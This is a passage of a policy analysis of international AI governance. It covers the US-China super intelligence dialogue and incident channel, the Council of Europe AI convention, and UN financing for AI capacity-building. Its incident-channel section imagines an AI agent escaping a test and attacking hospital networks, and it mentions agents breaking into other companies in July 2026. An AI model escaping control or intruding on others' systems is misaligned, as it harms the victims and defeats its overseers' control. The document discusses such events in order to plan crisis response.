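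| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |
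| Deadline for the channel | None | None |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's text doesn't use the term, and *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that a Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing "respects the U.S. formulation". The two governments probably mean the same technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. But the word normally means AI that far exceeds human ability, so the difference would matter if an official took the American term literally. For example, a chatbot that helped someone poison a town's water would have caused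 an AI incident without being superintelligent.

The dates differ slightly too, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Otherwise the passages match so closely that officials must have worked on them together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the governments count the September talks as the first.

The lack of a definition of "incident" is a bigger problem. Broadly, an AI incident is any event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, which would include a driverless car scraping a parked van. Stan reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. Neither text contains that limit. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

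### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. This time, accounts of the meeting differ in substance.

| Account | Form | On human control |
|---|---|---|
| China, 19 November | Written report by the state news agency | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
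| United States, 20 November | Television interview with Bessent | Both leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for human control but does not report an agreement on it or mention military decisions. According to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent counted the military understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip. The understanding does not appear in any joint written text.

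Bessent's wording is ambiguous. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first statement covers every military decision, even a drone's choice of route, while the second covers only major actions and would permit a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself if nobody considers that a major action. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it would describe an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes.

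The 2024 nuclear statement was much narrower, but both leaders affirmed it and it concerned one identifiable decision. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* nine days after the meeting. For now, that understanding is best treated as one minister's description of a conversation.

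Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that they wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September, he had told reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel exist?

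The dialogue has met once if the September talks count, and it is unclear whether it met again in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention a session of the dialogue, and the presidents' own conversation is a poor substitute for a meeting of the people who test models. By early December there was no public sign that a separate session had taken place.

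The channel still seems to be at the planning stage. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, paraphrased Bessent as saying in the same speech that the countries "are establishing" it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has reported using it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

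### How an incident channel works

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The line between Washington and Moscow was actually a teleprinter link. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963. Written messages gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages around the clock to find faults before a crisis occurred.

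During the war between Israel and its neighbours in June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to investigate an attack on an American ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

An AI channel could serve the same purpose. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company escapes from a test and starts breaking into the computers of American hospitals. Agents at American companies did something similar to other firms in July 2026. A working channel would then operate roughly like this:

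1. The company notices the escape and tells the Chinese government.
2. A duty officer in Beijing decides whether the event is serious enough to report.
3. The officer sends a short message describing what the agent is doing, when it started, which networks it has reached and whether anyone can stop it.
4. An officer in Washington confirms receipt and passes the message to people who can warn the hospitals.
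5. The two offices keep in touch until the agent is offline.

The most valuable part of the message might be the statement that the attack is an accident. American defenders would see only that someone in China was attacking hospitals, and might reasonably assume the Chinese state was responsible. A warning that arrived after the United States had retaliated would be nearly useless, so the officers would need to act within minutes or at most a few hours.

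The American officer might not believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The message becomes more credible if it includes information that is easy to check or that puts the sender at a disadvantage, such as the addresses the agent is using, which the Americans could then block.

### Why a line may go unanswered

China and the United States already have hotlines for political and military emergencies, but their record is poor. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials by telephone. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

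The equipment worked in both cases. A Chinese official who answers a call before the leadership has settled its position risks saying the wrong thing, so not answering is safer. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Some Chinese strategists have argued that crisis lines mainly help the United States by making it less dangerous for American forces to operate close to China.

AI incidents may be somewhat easier for the two governments to discuss, because many would start in a company and embarrass both equally. But a serious incident could look like an attack, and the governments would then have their old reasons to stay silent.

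Routine use helps to overcome these obstacles. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open centres that exchanged notices about matters such as planned missile tests, so officers on both sides got used to handling each other's messages when nothing was wrong. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing similarly need a habit of talking before the first AI emergency. According to the Chinese list of September outcomes, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

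### What this channel would need

The governments would have to settle several practical matters that their September texts leave out:

- **Contact points.** Each country needs an office that is open day and night, with translators and technical staff, and with permission to reply before ministers have met.
- **A definition of an incident.** If the threshold is too low, real warnings will get lost among trivial ones. If it is too high, officials will always find a reason to stay silent. A usable starting point might be any AI system that attacks computers in the other country and that its operator cannot stop.
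- **Protection of secrets.** A full report could reveal how a model works, or a software flaw that the receiving country's hackers could exploit. The governments could agree on a minimum message that identifies the danger and the targets but omits the method.
- **A rule on blame.** Officials will hesitate to send a warning if the other government can treat it as a confession and respond with sanctions.
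- **Reports from companies.** A government cannot pass on what its developers have not told it.

EconoTimes describes a channel through which each country would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. This is simpler than a channel for all AI incidents, but it would not cover an attack by a criminal group using a model that anyone can download. Both countries have reason to worry about such attacks, and in May Bessent named non-state actors as the reason for the talks.

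### Technical exchange first, or limits?

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest dialogue in which specialists from government agencies meet regularly to compare their safeguards and how they test for a short list of dangers. The list might include hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. Red lines and limits on releases could come later, once the two countries trust each other a little more.

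To avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both senior officials and experts. They would also keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open models off the agenda.

Others are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that somewhat constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The industry analyst Paul Triolo has proposed that the governments set up a mechanism for managing crises and define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed on a mechanism for managing crises, but not on any red lines.

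The disagreement depends on what makes AI dangerous between rivals. Exchanging methods helps both countries if the problem is that they lack good tests and safeguards, and it requires no verification. If the problem is that safeguards slow each country down in a race, parallel action is not enough, because each government will fear that the other is skipping them. Both problems probably exist. Technical exchange is still the more sensible first step, since governments that cannot agree on what an incident is are not ready to negotiate a limit on capabilities.

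### Do the talks favour China?

American officials who support the talks also speak of AI as a race. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Less than three weeks before the September agreement, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

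From that point of view, one objection to the talks is that American testers might teach Chinese developers things that help them catch up. Another is that China might use the dialogue to appear responsible while changing nothing at home.

The first objection seems weak as long as the talks concern testing methods, because the safety institutes already publish much of what they know. The talks have not led to China getting better chips either. The United States tightened its export restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Even McGuire, who favours tougher controls, thinks such controls are compatible with cooperation on safety.

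The worry that the talks provide cover for inaction is harder to answer. With no published agenda, minutes or definition of an incident, either government could claim to be managing the risks while doing very little.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want from the talks

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September visit that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). But when a reporter asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the UN should be the main channel (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Wang called for the two countries to discuss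 "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

The White House has ruled out using the talks to build global governance. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The two governments can share warnings without resolving the question of global governance, but they are unlikely to draft rules for anyone else together.

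Chinese scholars have been fairly optimistic. Fudan University (2026) published an assessment of the May summit that called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

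Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious before the summit. Asia Times (2026) summarised their view that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI despite the talks, which it had done by November.

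## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. States that ratify the convention accept legal duties, which start once it is in force, whereas the AI talks between the United States and China create no legal duties for either country. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

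The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, took part in the negotiations, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty. The report is a guide to the drafters' intentions, but it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. It mentions the Bletchley Declaration as one of the drafters' inspirations, though the treaty addresses a different kind of danger.

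The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) aims to make all work on AI systems, from design to retirement, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". It applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. The drafters were more concerned with AI in benefits offices, border posts and courtrooms than with models that could help someone make a virus. The treaty has no special rules for frontier AI, but as a "framework" convention it sets general principles, so states could add a more specific treaty on frontier models later.

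The drafters took the convention's broad definition of an AI system from the OECD. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes spam filters as well as chatbots, but not programs that only follow rules written by people.

### Public authorities, companies and the exceptions

Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms that act on their behalf. If a city hires a company to run software that allocates public housing, the company's work on that software falls under the convention.

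The duty is looser for everything else that companies do with AI. A party must "address risks and impacts" from private activity in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it must declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these include voluntary measures, so a government could rely partly on companies' own promises. A party may change its declaration at any time.

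By late October 2026, three signatories had filed declarations on how they would cover companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway and the EU chose to apply the full obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any.

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does cover ordinary policing, so it would apply to a face-recognition system that police use to catch shoplifters. A party would not have to apply it to an intelligence agency's use of the same system for national security.

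Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters a great deal for frontier AI because developers often discover dangerous abilities before release. A company that finds its newly trained model writes excellent malware would mostly be outside the convention at that point. The exemption probably would not cover tests like those in July 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies from test environments, because a test that can end with an agent reading strangers' files could interfere with privacy.

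### The duty to assess risk

Article 16 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures" to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. Parties must consider actual and potential impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their measures must take "due account of the severity and probability" of those impacts. According to the explanatory report, the duration and reversibility of the impacts also matter.

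Suppose a welfare agency with 200,000 claimants wants two AI tools. One is a chatbot that gives the wrong office address to one user in twenty. The other looks for fraud and automatically stops suspicious payments, including those of one honest claimant in five hundred. The chatbot's errors are far more probable, but they cost people a bus fare. The fraud tool wrongly cuts off the income of 400 people, some of whom may lose their homes before the agency corrects the error. Under Article 16, the fraud tool needs stronger safeguards, such as an official who checks each case before the payment stops.

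This improves on the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned the possible severity of harm but not its likelihood. The convention still has no scale for combining severity and likelihood, and no threshold above which a risk becomes unacceptable. In the case of those 400 people, one party could require human checks while another could decide that an apology and back payment were enough.

Article 16 also requires that the measures apply repeatedly during a system's life and include monitoring and written records. "Where appropriate", parties must consider the views of people whose rights are at stake, and require tests before first use and after significant changes. A party can carry out the assessment through a law that sorts systems into risk classes, or leave it to whoever runs each system. It may also limit the assessment to certain categories of system.

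The articles on remedies may be more useful to the claimants. Parties must ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially shaped, and can complain to a competent authority. These duties cover only systems with a significant effect on human rights, and each party judges for itself what is significant.

The provision on bans leaves even more to the parties. Each party must assess whether uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law call for a moratorium, a ban or "other appropriate measures". The party decides whether a use is incompatible, and then whether to ban it or take a milder measure. According to the explanatory report, governments should consider a ban only if the risk is unacceptable, and should review it later in case better safeguards appear. A country could ban live face recognition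 at demonstrations while its neighbour allowed it, and both would comply. Each party must carry out the assessment, but Article 16 sets no date for it.

### Cooperation and help for outsiders

The parties "shall co-operate" to achieve the convention's purpose. The word "shall" signals a legal duty, but the purpose is so general that it is hard to say what would breach that duty.

The duty to share information is somewhat more concrete. Parties must, "as appropriate", exchange relevant and useful information about aspects of AI that may have significant effects, good or bad, on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If Norwegian officials found that recruitment software on sale across Europe was rejecting women over fifty, they should tell the other parties. However, the convention names no office to receive such a warning and sets no deadline for sending it.

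The research exemption does not affect this duty, so a party can't withhold a finding merely because the model is still in the laboratory. It could cite national security instead, and would most likely do so for results about hacking or biological weapons. The institutes that test frontier models will probably keep sharing such results through their own agreements.

The convention uses "shall" for cooperation between parties, but parties are only "encouraged" to help states outside the treaty act in line with the convention and join it. The explanatory report states that such support does "not necessarily imply financial assistance". A two-day workshop for foreign judges would be enough, and a party may also choose to give no help. The provision on skills is firmer and requires parties to promote digital skills in their own populations, including expert skills for the people who assess AI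 risks.

Only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the other states that took part in the negotiations can currently sign the convention. Other countries, such as Kenya and India, must wait until it is in force and will then need an invitation to which every party has agreed, so the states with most to gain from help in joining cannot join yet. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, an assessment by London barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, is therefore only roughly right in describing the treaty as open to all states.

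### The follow-up conference

A Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat, will oversee the treaty. Its members are to discuss problems, exchange information, recommend how to interpret unclear terms, consider amendments and help settle disputes. Their recommendations will not be binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith. The Council of Europe's secretary general convenes the conference when necessary rather than on a fixed timetable, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. The organisation's own staff will support the conference, whereas the Seoul threshold plan never had such support.

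Each party must send the conference a report within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports must explain what the party has done about AI in the public sector and in private companies. Article 24 does not require anyone to publish them, and the conference will decide how detailed they must be.

The parties will do most of the supervision themselves. Each must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it is independent and impartial and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This body could be an existing data protection authority. Under the explanatory report, units inside government departments can also do the oversight, as long as they are sufficiently separate from the people they supervise.

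### Who has signed and ratified

Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Only two signatories have ratified.

| Position in late November 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Ratified | European Union (15 May 2026), Bosnia and Herzegovina (28 October 2026) |
| Signed but not ratified, members of the Council of Europe | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
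| Signed but not ratified, other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. So far the EU, which is not a member state, and Bosnia, which is, have ratified it. Three more signatories must ratify, including at least two member states. *Recent Changes for Treaties* (Council of Europe, 2026) records Bosnia's ratification in its October list, and the Council had added no others by 26 November. Because a waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027 even if the remaining three signatories ratified before the end of December.

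The European Union joined as a body, and no member state has signed separately. It joined after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain and the United States signed on the opening day in 2024. More than two years later, neither has ratified, so the convention's duties on risk would not bind them even if it were in force. American ratification looks unlikely under President Trump, whose science adviser has spoken out against global governance of AI. China and India took no part in the negotiations and have not signed.

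### Does a binding text achieve more?

Critics of the convention focus mostly on what its drafters left out. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had called for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders" with mechanisms to ensure that states implemented it. The Assembly warmly welcomed the finished draft, but the treaty falls short of what it had called for, because a party can exempt companies from the full obligations and the follow-up conference can only make recommendations. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe shaped how it covers public authorities and private actors.

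The AI convention does not create a court. Parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or use another peaceful means they both accept. People in the Council of Europe's member states can go to the European Court of Human Rights, but they have to show a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The EU's example gives little support to defenders' reply that ratification forces governments to change their laws. The AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025), five weeks before the convention opened for signature. The EU has now declared that it applies the treaty to companies through that act, so it seems to have ratified without needing new rules for them. The treaty permits this by letting parties "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report, existing measures can be as good as new ones, and a party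 may even use guidance or circulars that have no legal force.

A better argument for making the convention binding is that protections become harder to remove. If a later majority of EU governments wanted to abolish safety tests for risky systems, other parties could object that the EU was no longer meeting Article 16. Under a non-binding declaration, they could criticise the change but not call it a breach of a legal obligation. But the EU could leave the convention, and its withdrawal would take effect three to four months after it gave notice.

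The defenders' other main argument, that the convention requires regular reporting, is fairly strong. A government that must report on its work within two years needs someone to do that work, or at least to write the report. None of the summit declarations required such reports.

How much Article 16 itself demands is easiest to see from the fraud tool. Two governments could treat it very differently:

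| Part of the duty | A thorough government | A reluctant government |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Passes a law that requires a study before any agency buys such a tool | Sends agencies a circular asking them to keep human rights in mind |
| Weigh severity and probability | Sets a maximum rate of wrongly stopped payments | Lets the agency rate the tool "medium risk" |
| Consider those affected | Interviews claimants | Decides that this is not appropriate |
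| Test before use | Has outside auditors run the tool on old cases | Accepts the supplier's own tests |
| Keep records | Publishes the results | Files a short note |

The reluctant government has done very little for those 400 claimants, yet another party would struggle to prove that it had broken Article 16, because the text or the explanatory report leaves almost every step to national judgement. The government would find it harder to defend having no independent oversight body, giving claimants no way to complain, or sending no report after two years. Those failures are easy to see, and they would breach the treaty however the government interpreted "appropriate". Making the treaty legally binding therefore strengthens its plainest duties much more than its duties on risk.

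## Capacity-building at the United Nations

The Council of Europe's convention only encourages its parties to help other countries, and most of the world cannot yet join it. Every country has a seat at the United Nations, and developing countries hold most General Assembly votes, so their wish for a share in AI carries more weight there. Since 2024 the UN has set up a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a network of training centres. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, has also proposed a fund for poorer countries, but the fund had no money as of early December 2026.

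In UN usage, AI capacity-building means helping a country get the computing power, data, models and skills to use AI, develop a national strategy, and take part in international cooperation. This is much broader than the safety institutes' promise to strengthen one another's testing.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI led by the United States (78/265) on 21 March 2024 and another led by China (78/311) on 1 July. Both passed by consensus, and each country supported the other's text.

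| Point | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Main theme | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development | International cooperation on capacity-building |
| What capacity includes | Connectivity, infrastructure and skills, alongside national safeguards and testing for risks before release | Training, technical assistance, joint research and the transfer of technology |
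| Terms of the help | AI should respect human rights, and states should not use systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Help should follow developing countries' own needs and priorities, in a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Money | No sum | No sum |

The American-led resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Mills describes it as requiring human rights protections throughout an AI system's life, but Assembly resolutions are recommendations.

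The two texts overlap a good deal, and a government could follow both, but they differ in emphasis. If a country asked for help with a face-recognition system for its police, a donor guided by the American-led text would first ask whether the police could use the system without violating people's rights, while a donor guided by the Chinese-led text would give more weight to the country's request. The phrase about the business environment is probably a complaint about American export controls on chips, but it is vague enough that the United States could accept it.

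### The request in the Global Digital Compact

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation annexed to a General Assembly resolution. They asked the secretary-general to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity-building and stressed investment from companies and charitable foundations. The UN tracks this request on its website as *Objective 5.9*. Contributions would be voluntary, and the Assembly would not have to adopt any of the options.

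UN Secretary-General António Guterres was to take into account an idea from his High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that had just finished its work. He listed four of the group's proposals in remarks published by the United Nations: a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a global fund and a network for developing AI capacity. All of these except the fund now exist.

### A minimum for every country

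Guterres answered the request in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). Its central idea is a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", the least a country needs before it can try out AI for itself and make informed rules about it. This minimum has six components.

| Component | What a country would have |
|---|---|
| Computing power | A small local system with storage, reliable electricity and an internet connection, supplemented by rented cloud computing |
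| Data | Collections in local languages and on subjects such as farming and health |
| Models | Access to open models that local engineers can adapt |
| Skills | People in government and business who can develop, adapt or use AI |
| National strategy | A plan that sets priorities and rules |
| International cooperation | A share in other countries' data, models and experience, and a voice in talks on standards |

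The components depend on each other. If an agriculture ministry wants a telephone service that answers farmers' questions in their own language, its engineers can adapt an open model rather than build one. They need rented computing power, as well as recordings and text in that language, which may not exist. They also need someone who knows enough about crops to notice when the model recommends the wrong pesticide. A strategy would help the government decide whether to start this project before or after a similar one for clinics.

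Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". In tier 0, which he calls "AI nascent", electricity and internet connections are unreliable, few people have expertise, and the government has no AI strategy or no clear plan for carrying one out. A tier 1 country has a small group of professionals, basic computers at a university or public institution, and a few trials in fields such as health or education. Tier 4 countries, at the top, develop their own large models. The minimum capacity is meant to lift a country from tier 0 to tier 1.

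Guterres expects the minimum to be similar in scale everywhere at first. This is plausible for a strategy or a small computing centre, but much less so for skills, because populations vary so much. Ethiopia has well over a hundred million people, and several Pacific island states have fewer than a hundred thousand.

### What countries lack and what donors already offer

The report's clearest figures on need are for national AI strategies, which 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. The report does not total the cost of the missing computers, data and training. It suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help "a cohort of countries" move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. This estimate is hard to check because the report does not specify the number of countries or show how Guterres arrived at the sum.

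Large sums have already been announced for AI. In early 2025, a summit in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, and the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment. But Guterres points out that several such announcements named no clear source of funds, and that much of the money is for particular countries or regions. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere could still get nothing. Many small funds can also duplicate each other's work or pay for trials that are never expanded.

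The High-level Advisory Body considers the UN's existing funds a poor fit for AI capacity-building because they have little expertise in AI, struggle to raise money from companies, and do not always pay governments directly.

### The financing options

Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI that would pool voluntary contributions and have a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients. He also listed other ways to raise or spend money.

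| Option | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Governments and foundations pay into the fund, which finances countries' proposals | Aid budgets are under pressure |
| Share of technology transactions | Large platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions | A company can stop whenever it likes, and rivals that give nothing save money |
| Digital-asset contributions | Cryptocurrency exchanges donate a small amount per transaction | Income would swing with the market, and the fund would need safeguards against dirty money |
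| Co-financing | Development banks lend alongside the fund's grants | The country has to repay the loans |
| Performance-based grants | The fund pays as a country reaches agreed targets | The poorest countries may be unable to start work before the money arrives |
| AI development bonds | Investors provide money now, and donors repay them over many years | Donors must make long, legally binding pledges |
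| Debt swaps | A creditor cancels debt if the country spends the same amount on AI | The country gets no new cash and has less to spend on other needs |
| Investment in local companies | Public money absorbs some of the risk for private investors or local banks | It is likely to work only after a country has the minimum capacity |

To raise $3 billion in a year from a share of technology transactions, the companies would need $6 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.05%, or $30 trillion at 0.01%. Guterres's precedent is Unitaid, a health initiative that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 through a charge on airline tickets. That total is less than his upper figure and took nearly two decades to raise. Participating governments also made the airline charge compulsory, whereas the AI version would rely on donations.

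The bonds have a better precedent in the vaccine alliance Gavi, which used them to get money early:

1. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years.
2. The World Bank turns the pledges into bonds and sells them to investors.
3. Gavi receives the proceeds at once and spends them on vaccination.
4. The donors' yearly payments gradually repay the investors.

Bonds that donors repay over time nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. They suit vaccines because a child vaccinated today stays protected while donors are still paying. Guterres suggests using such bonds for data centres. The buildings and power lines would last, but AI chips are out of date within a few years, so donors could still be paying for the first chips long after they had stopped being useful.

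The idea of performance-based grants also comes from global health. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties its payments to results. AI capacity is harder to measure than the number of patients a health programme treats, and a government could meet a target such as "adopt a national strategy" by having a consultant write one.

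Guterres also proposed two cheaper measures. Funders could meet every quarter to compare plans and avoid paying for the same thing twice, and a matching service could link countries with companies or universities that offer training or computing time. The companies would charge cost price, or at least less than the market rate, in return for access to new markets and talent. This might be the fastest help for a country with no budget, but a ministry that trains its staff on one company's cloud service will find it expensive to switch to another.

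As one example of such non-financial help, the report cites a German course for officials and states that over 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This presumably means that they worked on a strategy, since individual officials do not implement national strategies.

### Three billion dollars among 92 countries

In February 2026 Guterres told the New Delhi summit, "Our target is $3 billion" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026), which was the top of his range. He said this was less than one per cent of the yearly revenue of a single technology company, which is true of the very largest.

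The fund would start with the two lowest tiers. Guterres expects these to be mostly least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, and 92 UN members belong to at least one of those groups. If $3 billion were divided equally among those 92, each would get about $32.6 million, or roughly $8 million to $16 million a year over two to four years.

A country that spent a quarter of its share of the $3 billion fund on advanced AI chips could buy about 160, at $50,000 each including the server and cooling. At that price, the entire fund would buy 60,000 chips for all 92 countries together, fewer than the largest American developers run at a single site.

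Brookings reports that the UN's scientific panel has found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. A $3 billion fund is meant to let countries use and adapt AI, not to change those shares, which it would barely affect. For that purpose, $32.6 million would go quite far, because half of it would pay a hundred specialists $40,000 a year for four years.

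Paying the specialists in the fifth year is a bigger problem. Guterres wants the fund to close once it has met its goals. He expects tier 1 countries to find it easier to get development finance, but in his own report he describes private loans as extremely difficult for them to obtain. Some countries might train a hundred specialists and then lose them to better-paid jobs abroad.

### What donors have pledged

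As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any government or company had pledged money to the Global Fund. Guterres said in Shanghai in July that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In late November, allAfrica (2026) still described the fund as his proposal.

The Digital Cooperation Fund, an older UN fund, received total commitments of $8.6 million between its launch in 2023 and March 2026, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Its donors include Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation, and its money also has to cover matters such as digital identity systems and open-source software. The Global Fund would need about 350 times as much to reach $3 billion.

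Guterres leaves office at the end of December after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical moment for AI governance. It is also critical for the fund, because no government has championed the fund as publicly as he has.

### The network of centres

The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building has advanced further, probably because members can join by offering what they already do. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the work and, as Zawya reported, jointly urged other countries to take part.

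Fourteen countries had nominated centres by 20 February 2026, according to *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), Digital Watch's record of a session at the New Delhi summit. Six were African (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five Asian (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others were Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. None of the 14 belongs to the G7. Only six are among the 92 vulnerable states, so most of the countries that need the network's help were not yet in it.

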